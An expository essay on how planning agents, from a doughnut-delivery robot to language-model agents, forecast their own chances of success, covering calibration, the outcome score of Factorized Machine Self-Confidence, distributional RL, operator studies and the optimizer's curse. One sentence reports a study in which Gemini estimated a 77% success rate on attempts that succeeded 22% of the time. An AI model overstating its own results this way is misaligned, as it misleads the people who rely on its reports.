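# How an agent can judge its chances from the outcomes it predicts, and why those predictions miss

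## What an agent predicts about its results, and what makes the prediction right

A planning agent chooses what to do by predicting the likely results of its actions. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, an assistant built on a language model, or a person. Choosing a plan this way also produces, with little extra work, a prediction of how the plan will turn out. The agent or its supervisor can use that prediction to decide whether to go ahead, get help or turn the task down. This self-assessment is more useful the more closely the predicted results match the actual ones.

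### A robot with a delivery to make

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately simple example in which a driverless truck must carry doughnuts across a road network to a customer while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human dispatcher, who knows little about the truck's software, decides before the trip whether to let it go.

The *state* is where the robot and the gang are at a given moment. The *actions* are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that expresses what the designers want: −100 for every step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches it, and +1,000 on arrival. The *return* is the total reward over one run. A robot that spends six steps on the road and then arrives has a return of 400, and one that the gang catches after three steps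 has a return of −1,300. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *world model* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. This robot's designers wrote its world model by hand, while other agents learn theirs from data.

The robot can use these parts to simulate a trip, called a *rollout*. It begins in a starting state, looks up the policy's action, draws the next state from the world model, adds the reward, and repeats until it arrives or the gang catches it. Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts from the same start, under the best policy the model allows, and plotted the returns. The histogram has two humps, one for arrivals and one for captures, and captures were slightly more common. Since no better policy was available, the low chance of success comes from the hard town and the bad starting position.

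Calculating a chance of success from the histogram requires a definition of success. The researchers set the outcome threshold z* at a return of zero, which means reaching the customer within ten steps and without capture. The robot's forecast is the share of simulated returns at or above z*. The average return would be a poor substitute. If 45% of runs ended at 400 and 55% at −1,300, the average would be −535, a return that no run produces.

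Simulating more runs makes the forecast more precise, up to a point. With 10,000 runs and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so if a forecast misses by twenty points, the error comes from something that went into the simulation.

### Where the prediction and the result come apart

The probability of any particular run is a product:

P(run) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

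Here s₀ is the starting state, π is the probability that the policy picks an action, and T is the probability of the next state. Adding up the probabilities of all runs that share a return Z gives the distribution over returns. There are two such distributions, because the robot computes with its own versions of the three ingredients while the world supplies the real ones:

Anticipated: P(Z | believed model, believed starting state, planned policy)

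Realised: P(Z | true dynamics, actual starting state, executed policy)

The trip's outcome is a single draw from the realised distribution. A difference in any ingredient can make the predicted distribution differ from the realised one, and the prediction can err in either direction.

An outdated model can make an agent's forecast too low or too high. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that a gang changes how it chases a robot because fuel has become expensive. If the gang now gives up each chase after a few steps, a robot that still simulates its old behavior will underestimate its chances. If the gang instead saves fuel by lying in wait at spots that are hard to escape, the robot will overestimate them. The overall size of the model's error is a poor guide to the damage it does. In an experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), the researchers added noise to one variable on which the planner's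 choice of goal depended. The planner succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, entered a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. In most of the failures that the paper plots, the planner had committed to the wrong goal. The model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail.

Predictions are also harder to get right when the agent cannot fully observe its starting state. In an earlier version of the example, from *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), the vehicle has to infer its pursuer's position from roadside sensors that cover only parts of the road network and sometimes raise false alarms. Every simulated rollout therefore starts from a guess, and even a sensible guess assigns probability to several junctions when the pursuer is at only one of them. So a forecast that is right over many mornings can still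 be far off on any given morning.

An agent can mispredict the policy it will follow, even though it writes that policy itself, because many planners never compute a complete policy in advance. They search again at each step for as long as time allows, and a processor that overheats on a hot day searches less in that time than the one that produced the forecast. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a road network with several escape routes twice, once with a fully computed policy and once with a policy that the solver had not finished computing. With the unfinished policy, every simulated return fell below zero. That forecast was correct for the unfinished policy, but a robot that forecast with the finished policy and drove with the unfinished one would have been badly overconfident.

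How the agent chose its plan also affects whether its prediction is right. Suppose the estimate for each route is slightly off, with no overall tendency to be too high or too low. The route with the highest estimate will usually be one whose estimate was too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Small errors that would have cancelled out across all the routes therefore bias the estimate for the route the robot takes.

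Finally, a forecast may be accurate but predict the wrong quantity. A robot that evades the gang for 25 steps without reaching the customer has a return of −2,500, which is worse than if it were captured after three steps. Israelsen and colleagues concede that the return in their example measures how quickly the robot reaches its goal, not how well it evades the gang. A dispatcher who cares most about keeping the truck would learn little from such a forecast. Changing the rewards to suit the dispatcher would also change the policy, so the old threshold would no longer mean the same thing.

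Their framework has separate indicators for several of these weak points, including the soundness of the model, the quality of the solver, the fit with what the user wanted, and the record of past attempts. They work out detailed computations only for the solver and the outcome distribution. They condense the distribution into a score based on how far returns lie above or below z*. They also admit that the data for all these self-assessments come largely from the agent's own version of the task.

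### Chance and ignorance

A forecast of 0.5 can arise in two different situations. In one town the gang tosses a fair coin at a junction, the robot's model includes the coin, and half of all trips succeed. In another town the gang has a fixed habit that the robot has not yet learned. Under one possible habit 90% of trips succeed, under the other 10%, and the robot gives the two equal weight, so its forecast for the first trip is also 0.5. After one successful trip, the forecast should stay at 0.5 in the coin-tossing town but rise to 0.82 in the other, because success is nine times as likely under the favourable habit.

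Researchers call chance in the world *aleatoric* uncertainty and ignorance about the world *epistemic* uncertainty. Simulating many runs inside a single model captures only chance. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a paper on agents that learn the whole distribution of returns, states that this distribution describes the randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment and excludes uncertainty about the environment itself. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accounts for ignorance by drawing one possible model, averaging the returns under it, and repeating with other possible models. The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the agent is about the world. In the second town, the averages would be success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. A robot with only one of the two habits in its model would forecast 0.9 or 0.1, and 10,000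 rollouts would make that forecast look very reliable.

The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on the model. A gang's turns may look random to a robot that tracks only positions but be fairly predictable to one that also tracks the gang's fuel. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise, except for quantum events such as radioactive decay. It is disputed whether noise that a richer model could explain should count as irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, finds that the answer depends on the definition and on the class of models considered.

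Many machine learning texts define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves with a small example that this definition conflicts with how the field measures epistemic uncertainty. In the example, an agent can observe either fair coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit or the hidden bit itself. Any number of coin flips teaches it nothing about the bit, while a single observation from the other source reveals it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into chance, ignorance that more of the same data removes, and ignorance that only data from a different source removes.

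The delivery robot may make a thousand trips on the north side of town and learn nothing about an ambush at the southern bridge. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks can shrink to zero while their ignorance remains. Engineers commonly use this disagreement to measure ignorance, so an agent that relies on it may be most confident where it has no relevant experience.

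### Testing a forecast

Suppose the robot forecasts a 0.8 chance of success and the gang catches it. The forecast may still have been right, since a correct forecast of 0.8 allows for failure one time in five. A single result can refute only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1. A blog post on climate predictions, *probabilistic forecasting primer* (2011), applies the same reasoning to official statements that some event is "likely". No single outcome is improbable enough to refute one such statement, but a large set of them is easy to test together. If ten independent forecasts of 0.8 were correct, the chance of ten captures would be about one in ten million, so ten captures would justify rejecting the forecasts.

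The assumption of independence fails, though, when the outcomes all depend on something the agent doesn't know. In the town where the gang has one of two habits, a robot that forecasts 0.5 for each of ten trips before making any of them will fail on all ten with probability 0.17, because the gang keeps the same habit throughout. If the outcomes were independent, that probability would be 0.001. A fair test should therefore pool forecasts from many towns and many gangs.

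*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic account of such pooling. A tester collects all the occasions on which a forecaster gave a probability close to 30% and finds the proportion on which the event occurred. If that proportion is also 30%, and the same agreement holds at every other level, the forecaster is well *calibrated*. Nobody needs to know the "true" probability on any single occasion, or even to believe that there is one. Dawid requires the tester to choose which occasions to include before seeing their results, because a tester who chose afterwards could keep only the failures.

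Dawid also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns the result of each forecast before making the next, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the record shows. Agents that forecast by simulation have much the same problem. If the robot checks its forecasts against further runs of its own world model, the two will agree because they come from the same source, so evidence of miscalibration has to come from real trips.

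### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose a robot would succeed at 30 of 100 possible deliveries. Its dispatcher gains one point for each delivery, loses one for each capture, and sends the robot whenever the forecast is above 0.5. The table compares four agents.

| Agent | Forecasts | Average forecast minus success rate | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Dispatcher's points |
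|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for every task | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −40 |
| B | 0.3 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 for 40 tasks (24 succeed), 0.1 for 60 tasks (6 succeed) | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | +8 |
| D | 0.95 for the same 40 tasks, 0.7 for the same 60 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.42 | −40 |

*Overconfidence* is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Agent A is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Real systems can be as overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model, when assessing completed attempts, estimated the success rate at 77% when it was 22%.

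To compute *expected calibration error*, an evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin. The evaluator then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. In the plain average, by contrast, errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that forecast 0 for the 40 better tasks and 0.5 for the 60 worse ones would average 0.3 despite being wrong about both groups.

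Agent B has no calibration error, yet the dispatcher cannot use its forecasts to choose among the tasks. B lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed. The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn success had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. A tie counts as half, as in the formula that *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies to AI agents, so any agent that gives every task the same forecast scores 0.5.

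Agent D ranks the tasks as C does and has the same AUROC, but it ruins the dispatcher, as A does. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that stretching or shrinking the forecasts leaves AUROC unchanged, so a signal can discriminate well while being badly calibrated. Once the dispatcher has enough past results to read D's 0.95 as 0.6 and its 0.7 as 0.1, D's corrected forecasts match C's. A can't be corrected this way because it gives every task the same number, which leaves no ranking to recover.

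The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It responds to both qualities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Murphy, writing in 1973, with the standard way of taking it apart:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration penalty

Uncertainty depends only on the success rate and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all four agents. Resolution measures how far the success rates in an agent's groups of tasks differ from its overall rate. It is 0.06 for C and D and zero for A and B. The calibration penalty, which Murphy called reliability, is 0.25 for A, about 0.27 for D and zero for B and C. On the Brier score alone, B looks far better than D, although D has information about the tasks and B has none. This supports the common advice, noted in *A Consequentialist Critique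 of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), to report AUROC and calibration error side by side.

Calibration matters to the dispatcher because it makes the predicted total benefit match the actual total. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) shows this formally for forecasts that are calibrated on the groups of cases that a decision rule treats alike. C's forecasts imply 40 trips with 24 deliveries and 16 captures, a gain of 8 points, which is what the dispatcher gets. A's forecasts imply a gain of 60 points, but the dispatcher loses 40.

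*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) labels each run as a confident success, an overconfident failure, an underconfident success or an aware failure. The labels are meant for training an agent and are useful for that, but a count of "overconfident failures" does not show that the agent is overconfident. An agent that forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on every attempt, and is perfectly calibrated, would still fail one attempt in five, and those failures would all be labeled overconfident.

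AUROC can mislead when the agent gives forecasts during a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the forecast at each step as the probability that the current attempt will succeed, given everything so far. Such forecasts can score well because some tasks are easier than others, because the agent can tell that this attempt is going well, or because long attempts tend to fail. In Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts in three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In two of the three, it beat the confidence that the agent had been trained to express. Comparing successes with failures on the same task, at the same step, keeps task difficulty and attempt length from raising the score. In the dispatcher's case, this comparison tests whether the robot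 can tell, halfway across a familiar town, that today's trip is going wrong, rather than only which towns are dangerous.

### Four views

Researchers hold four broad views on how far an agent should trust the distribution of outcomes it predicts. The most direct is that an agent with a decent model can read its chances from its own simulated results. Decision analysts object that the agent picked its plan for its high estimate, so the estimate should be corrected downwards before anyone relies on it. Others, drawing mainly on research into human planning, would set aside the details of the plan and ask how often similar undertakings have succeeded. A fourth view is that a forecast made at the start becomes outdated, so the agent should keep comparing events with its predictions during the task and revise them. A single agent could combine all four approaches, but researchers disagree about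 which error usually does the most harm: a faulty model, the selection of the plan, neglect of the record, or a failure to notice that circumstances have changed.

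## The view that an agent can read its chances from its own predictions

Of the four views, this one requires the least new machinery, because an agent that plans with a model can already simulate a task and count how often the result is good enough. It can do this even for a task it has never attempted, such as a delivery in a town where nobody has made one before. Control engineers have relied on a similar self-assessment for decades. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, give the example of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the position of a moving object from noisy sensors and computes the likely size of the error in each estimate. Engineers trust those error figures once they have tuned the filter and checked it against simulations and real sensor data. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that a robot's assessment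 of its own limits could deserve the same trust if it accurately reflects how well the robot's models and algorithms fit the task.

The most developed version of the view is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the framework that Israelsen and colleagues illustrate with the doughnut truck. Hutchins and colleagues had earlier coined the term "machine self-confidence" for a display that alerted operators to a system's weak points, but human experts had to enter the confidence values by hand. The later framework computes them from quantities the planner produces anyway. It is called "factorized" because it divides self-confidence into five factors: expected outcome, solver (the algorithm that computes the policy), model, user intent and past experience.

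### Why an average is not enough

Planners usually choose a policy for its average return, but the average can hide how often the policy fails. Suppose the truck has two routes. On the northern route, it always gets through in nine steps, for a return of 100. On the southern route, nine times in ten it gets through in six steps, for a return of 400, but one time in ten the gang chases it for sixteen steps and catches it, for a return of −2,600. Both routes average 100, so a dispatcher who sees only the average can't tell which one is safe.

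Israelsen and colleagues also object that the planner's averages have no fixed meaning. Designers adjust the reward numbers until the robot behaves well. Doubling every reward would turn an average of 100 into 200 without changing how the truck drives. And no one could sensibly set a minimum acceptable average for every state the truck might reach.

Israelsen and colleagues therefore scored the predicted results with a separate function, which they call a *meta-utility*. It plays no part in choosing the policy, so the evaluator can set it before or after the planning to suit the result they need. Ideally it should rise whenever the planner finds a better policy, and it should weigh results roughly as people do. To model how people weigh results, they turned to Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses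 more than equal gains, and give too much weight to extreme results. Fitting the theory to an individual dispatcher is hard, so they adopted a simpler measure that financial analysts use to compare investments. Their version keeps the reference point but counts a point lost the same as a point gained.

### Computing the outcome score

The score uses the same simulated returns Z and threshold z* as a forecast of success. The agent averages how far the runs end above the threshold, counting a run that falls short as zero. Separately, it averages how far the runs end below the threshold, counting a run that succeeds as zero. These two averages are the upper and lower partial moments:

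UPM = E[max(Z − z*, 0)]

LPM = E[max(z* − Z, 0)]

E stands for the average over all runs. The ratio r = UPM/LPM is 1 when gains and shortfalls balance, 0 when no run clears the threshold, and infinite when none falls short. To get a number that people can read, Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio and pass it through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−log r)) − 1 = (r − 1) / (r + 1) = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

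One of their test cases is a task that ends at +25 or −5 with equal chances. With z* at 0, the upper moment is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the lower one is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 2/3, although the chance of success is only one half. The table shows this case and five others, all with z* at 0. The last row is the earlier example of a hard town.

| Possible results | Chance of success | Average | UPM | LPM | Score |
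|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 0.50 | 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +1 (90%) or −9 (10%) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Northern route: always 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Southern route: 400 (90%) or −2,600 (10%) | 0.90 | 100 | 360 | 260 | 0.16 |
| 400 (45%) or −1,300 (55%) | 0.45 | −535 | 180 | 715 | −0.60 |

The score separates the two routes that the average could not. But it is 0 both for an even chance of winning or losing one point and for a task that succeeds nine times in ten and fails badly the tenth time. A dispatcher might feel very differently about those two. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score could come from likely gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from likely small losses with a remote chance of a very large gain.

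In the formula, UPM − LPM equals the average return minus the threshold, because for any run the amount above the threshold minus the amount below it is Z − z*. UPM + LPM is the average distance from the threshold. The score is therefore positive exactly when the average return exceeds the threshold. The measure is meant to improve on the average, but the spread of results changes only how far the score lies from zero, not its sign.

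In some cases the score also breaks the rule that a better policy should score higher. A task that is certain to end at +1 has an average of 1 and a score of 1. If the planner took the gamble on +25 or −5 instead, its average would rise to 10 but its score would fall to 2/3. Every task that always succeeds also scores 1, no matter how far its outcomes exceed the threshold, whereas in the engineering practice that inspired the framework, confidence grows with the safety margin.

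Rare disasters make the score hard to estimate, because it depends on the size of the losses. Suppose a task ends at +100 in 99% of cases and at −9,900 in the other 1%. Its true score is 0. An agent that simulates the task 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the bad result, in which case it will report a score of 1. The agent needs far more runs to estimate this score accurately than to estimate a chance of success to within a few percentage points.

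The score can still be useful, but a score of 2/3 does not mean a two-in-three chance of success. Israelsen and colleagues say that machine self-confidence is generally not the same as the likelihood of success. They also leave the steepness of the S-shaped curve adjustable. Doubling it would raise the score for the gamble on +25 or −5 from 0.67 to 0.92 without any change in the forecast.

### Scoring plain success, and ranked outcomes

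An evaluator who cares only whether the task succeeds can ignore the size of the margins and count every run as 1. The upper moment then becomes the chance of success, the lower moment becomes the chance of failure, and their ratio becomes the odds of success. Israelsen and colleagues call this zero-order version the Omega ratio, although in finance that name usually refers to the ratio with margins. If the chance of success is p, the ratio is p/(1 − p), and the same mapping to the range from −1 to 1 gives 2p − 1. The gamble on +25 or −5 now scores 0 and the southern route scores 0.8. Anyone can convert this score back into a probability and test it against results, but the score no longer shows that the southern route's failures are ruinous.

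Often a user cares about something other than the return, such as the time a task takes or how many goals the robot reaches. *Generalized outcome assessment* extends the score to any results that the user can put in order. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, give the example of a user who wants a task finished within 60 seconds, so that finishing in 45 seconds is better than finishing in 65. The evaluator ranks the possible results from worst to best, picks the lowest acceptable rank as z*, and computes:

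Upper moment = sum over ranks z ≥ z* of (z − z* + 1) × P(z)

Lower moment = sum over ranks z < z* of (z* − z) × P(z)

P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end in rank z. Without the added 1, a result exactly at the threshold would count as zero.

For the truck, the ranks might be capture (1), a safe return without delivering (2), a late delivery (3) and a delivery on time (4), with z* at 3. If the chances of these outcomes are 20%, 10%, 30% and 40%, the chance of success is 70%. The upper moment is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 and the lower moment is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, so the score is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38.

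With ranking, the user doesn't have to assign a point value to a lost truck, but all neighbouring ranks are treated as equally far apart. If the evaluator split the on-time deliveries evenly into "on time" and "early", the score would rise to 0.44 with no change to the trip. Conlon and colleagues map the ratio to a range from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Their printed formula omits the logarithm, and without it no score could fall below one half.

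In simulations of the truck, the original score, which uses margins, behaved as its designers intended. Israelsen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips on each of three road networks, always using the best available policy. In the first network, the gang cuts off every route, and the score is −1. The second has only a few paths to the customer, so success depends on the gang happening to move the right way, and the score is still low. The third has several escape routes, and the score is much higher. These runs, like any check against the robot's own model, can't show whether its forecasts are right.

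### Learning the distribution without a model

Everything so far requires simulated runs, which an agent can produce only if it has a model. Many agents learn by trial and error without one, and Israelsen and colleagues list the need for a model among the main limitations of their method. *Distributional reinforcement learning* gives agents without a model another way to obtain the distribution of returns.

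It extends *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps, for every state and action, an estimate of the average return that will follow. After each step the agent moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state. The distributional version keeps a whole distribution for each state and action, and updates it by the same logic:

Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

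The two sides are equal as distributions. R is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To update, the agent shrinks its distribution for the next state by γ and shifts it by the reward. Over many experiences, it blends the results for all the states that may come next. Once learning has settled, the agent can look up the share of the distribution above a threshold without running a simulation. The evaluator has to state that threshold as a discounted return, and learns nothing about results other than the return, such as how long the task will take.

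The algorithms differ in how they store the distribution. C51, a categorical algorithm, fixes a set of possible returns in advance and learns the probability of each. Quantile algorithms learn the return at each percentile instead. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) compared these algorithms on a seven-by-seven grid, where an agent had to reach a target and avoid a trap while chance affected both its moves and its rewards. The task is simple enough that they could work out the best policy by hand, run it many times, and plot the true distribution of returns beside the learned ones. C51 reproduced the true distribution's separate humps fairly well. Three quantile algorithms, QR-DQN, IQN and FQF, also learned an optimal policy but did not reproduce the shape. Théate and colleagues conclude that such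 algorithms preserve the average return but distort the rest of the distribution.

They trace the distortion to the blending step. Suppose the truck reaches a junction with two equally likely branches, one certain to finish at 400 and the other at −1,300. The correct blend gives each result a probability of one half. An algorithm that averages the two distributions percentile by percentile gets (400 − 1,300)/2 = −450 at every percentile. The average is right, but the agent forecasts a single result that never happens, and its forecast chance of success is 0 instead of 0.5.

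Théate and colleagues did not prove that this happens in general. Their explanation fits a quantile algorithm they built themselves. The other three train by quantile regression, which its users claim avoids bias, so the cause of their errors is less certain. The evidence also comes from only one small grid. Still, the finding is a useful warning, because checking how well the agents performed would not have exposed the fault. C51 has a different weakness, which is that designers must guess the range of possible returns before training. If the range is too narrow, it cuts off the extremes, which matter most to anyone worried about disasters.

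### Comparing the forecasts with results

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) provide the best evidence for this view in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, where they compared an agent's forecasts of success with actual outcomes. The agent forecasts with a learned world model, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps and samples random hidden variables, so it can produce many different futures from one starting point. They trained the model on recordings of random actions, which kept it from being tied to any one task. To make a forecast, they gave it only the starting state. A planner then chose an action at each imagined step, and the model predicted the next state. The forecast was the share of imagined runs that succeeded.

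Acharya and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in the other, a jointed arm has to push a ball to a target and leave it there moving slowly. Some versions added random noise to the actions. In another version of the pushing task, the arm's strength varied between 50% and 100%, and the model had no information about it. For comparison, they tested a network that also produces random futures but has no memory, and one that has memory but predicts only a single future. The table gives Brier scores over 1,000 forecasts per task, where lower is better.

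| Task | Memory and random futures | Random futures, no memory | Memory, single future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The model with both features did best in every row. A network that predicts a single future can only forecast 0 or 1, so its Brier score is the share of its forecasts that were wrong, which was nearly half on the noisy pole task. Both of the weaker models did worse on that task than an agent that always answered 0.5, which would have scored 0.25. Simulating the future therefore gives a useful forecast only if the model can represent chance and remember what has happened.

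Whether 0.084 is a good score depends on how often the arm succeeds. If it succeeded on half of the tasks, always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, and the model would be much better than that. If it succeeded on 90%, always forecasting 0.9 would score 0.09, and the model would be only slightly better. Acharya and colleagues also plotted forecasts against observed success rates for the pushing task. The best model's forecasts were closest to the line of perfect calibration, though not on it, while those of the network without memory clustered towards 0 and 1.

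The same imagined runs can provide forecasts of other results. From one starting position, the model gave an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would go faster than 0.8 metres per second. A user could check statements like these one by one. The score based on margins is harder to test, because no single delivery can show whether a score of 2/3 was right.

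These results support the view for cases where the agent acts in the same world it learned from. Acharya and colleagues state that their model captures chance in the environment but not the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what it has learned, and that it needs further work for situations unlike its training data. An operator would most want a warning in those situations.

### Showing the forecast to an operator

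An accurate forecast is of little use if people ignore or misread it. Israelsen and colleagues recruited 255 people online to act as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. For each of 40 randomly assigned trips, participants decided whether to send the truck or cancel. Successful deliveries earned a reward, captures brought a heavy penalty and cancellations a light one. Participants saw a verbal version of the outcome score, the solver score, both or neither, and those who saw both performed best. Israelsen and Ahmed report that the scores made almost no difference to how long people took to decide. Trust in the truck rose only slightly. The researchers take this as a good sign because the deliveries were hard and often failed, so a large rise would have suggested that the reports impressed people more than they informed them.

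Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave 155 online participants more control. Each guided a simulated robot across a mostly dark map and could steer it, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Driving into a hidden crater ended the mission, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants began each mission with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they steered. Before some missions, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For part of the group, the researchers replaced these reports with random ones.

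Participants who received genuine reports failed significantly less often than those who received none. The effect was modest. The published test statistic implies an association of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the paper gives 0.22. Participants also left more of the driving to the robot after a confident report and took over more after a poor one. Their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly.

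Participants also tended to follow the random reports. An operator who believes whatever the robot forecasts will be misled by bad forecasts, so the benefit depends on the accuracy that Acharya and colleagues measured. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from accuracy, because participants aborted more missions when they had a report, and any warning might make people more cautious. Comparing failure rates between genuine and random reports would help to settle this, but Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of that analysis. Later in 2022, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, reported better performance, better-informed choices about when to rely on the robot, and increased trust.

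### What the outcome score takes for granted

Critics of this view can cite two of its advocates, Israelsen and Ahmed, who write that they and their colleagues studied the outcome and solver factors with the other factors fixed at ideal levels. They assumed that the robot had understood its user perfectly and that its model described the task perfectly. The early outcome score also assumed that the robot had the best possible policy. A score computed this way estimates the agent's chances on the assumption that the agent is right about everything else.

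The reply is that the other factors exist to test these suppositions. A dispatcher who sees a high outcome score beside a poor solver score knows not to rely on the outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a badly computed policy makes the outcome score unreliable, but a low outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver score. Both scores depend on the model.

The solver factor is the best developed of these checks. The designers choose a trusted solver, which may be the same algorithm with far more computing time, and run it in advance on many sample tasks. They then train a second model to predict, from the features of a task, the mean and spread of the returns that the trusted solver would achieve. In the field, the robot simulates its own policy and measures how far and in which direction its distribution of returns differs from the predicted one. The result runs from 0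 to 2, and 1 means the robot's solver is as good as the trusted one.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the solver factor on two road networks, this time running the trusted solver directly. On a network with 13 junctions, solvers that looked six or more steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked nine steps ahead. On a network with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, higher than several that looked further ahead. The researchers suggest that those solvers detected danger ahead and waited, incurring a penalty for every step. The check is useful because a designer could easily assume that looking further ahead always helps.

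The method is limited because it describes each distribution only by its mean and spread. Israelsen and colleagues admit that this sometimes fits the truck poorly, because the distribution of its returns has two peaks. Also, if the trusted solver plans with the same flawed model as the robot, their predictions may match perfectly and both be wrong.

Conlon and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that researchers had fully implemented and validated only the outcome and solver factors. They then added a measure of model quality, which compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions and can prompt a new forecast during the task. Such a check needs observations, so it can't help a dispatcher before the first trip in a new town.

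The factors for user intent and past experience are still largely proposals. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether a formal description of a task can represent everything the user cares about, or whether it actually does. They describe what the past experience factor should do, such as draw on other trucks' trips, but give no worked-out method for computing it.

Even a complete set of factors would not correct the forecast. A poor model score shows the dispatcher that the outcome score is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low. Israelsen and colleagues have not settled how to combine the five factors. The simplest options they suggest are to report them side by side or to use the lowest as the overall score.

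## The view that predictions must be corrected because the best-looking plan was chosen

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the plan with the best estimate to do worse, on average, than that estimate, even if no estimate was biased before the comparison. *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984) examined the gap between what a choice yields and what the decision-maker expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its current name, showed that it can be large and proposed a correction. Smith and Winkler suspect that the effect explains some of executives' scepticism about analysts' figures.

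### Why the winner disappoints

The proof takes a few lines. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, such as a plan's real chance of success, and let Vᵢ be the agent's estimate of it. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the analysis it would average μᵢ. Call the truly best option b and the option with the highest estimate c. Then V_c is at least as large as V_b, because the agent chose c for its estimate, and μ_c is no larger than μ_b, because b is the best. It follows that

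V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

Which option is best does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the agent's disappointment, must therefore average at least zero. It averages more than zero whenever the errors are large enough that the agent sometimes picks an option other than b. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or about whether the errors are equally large for every option.

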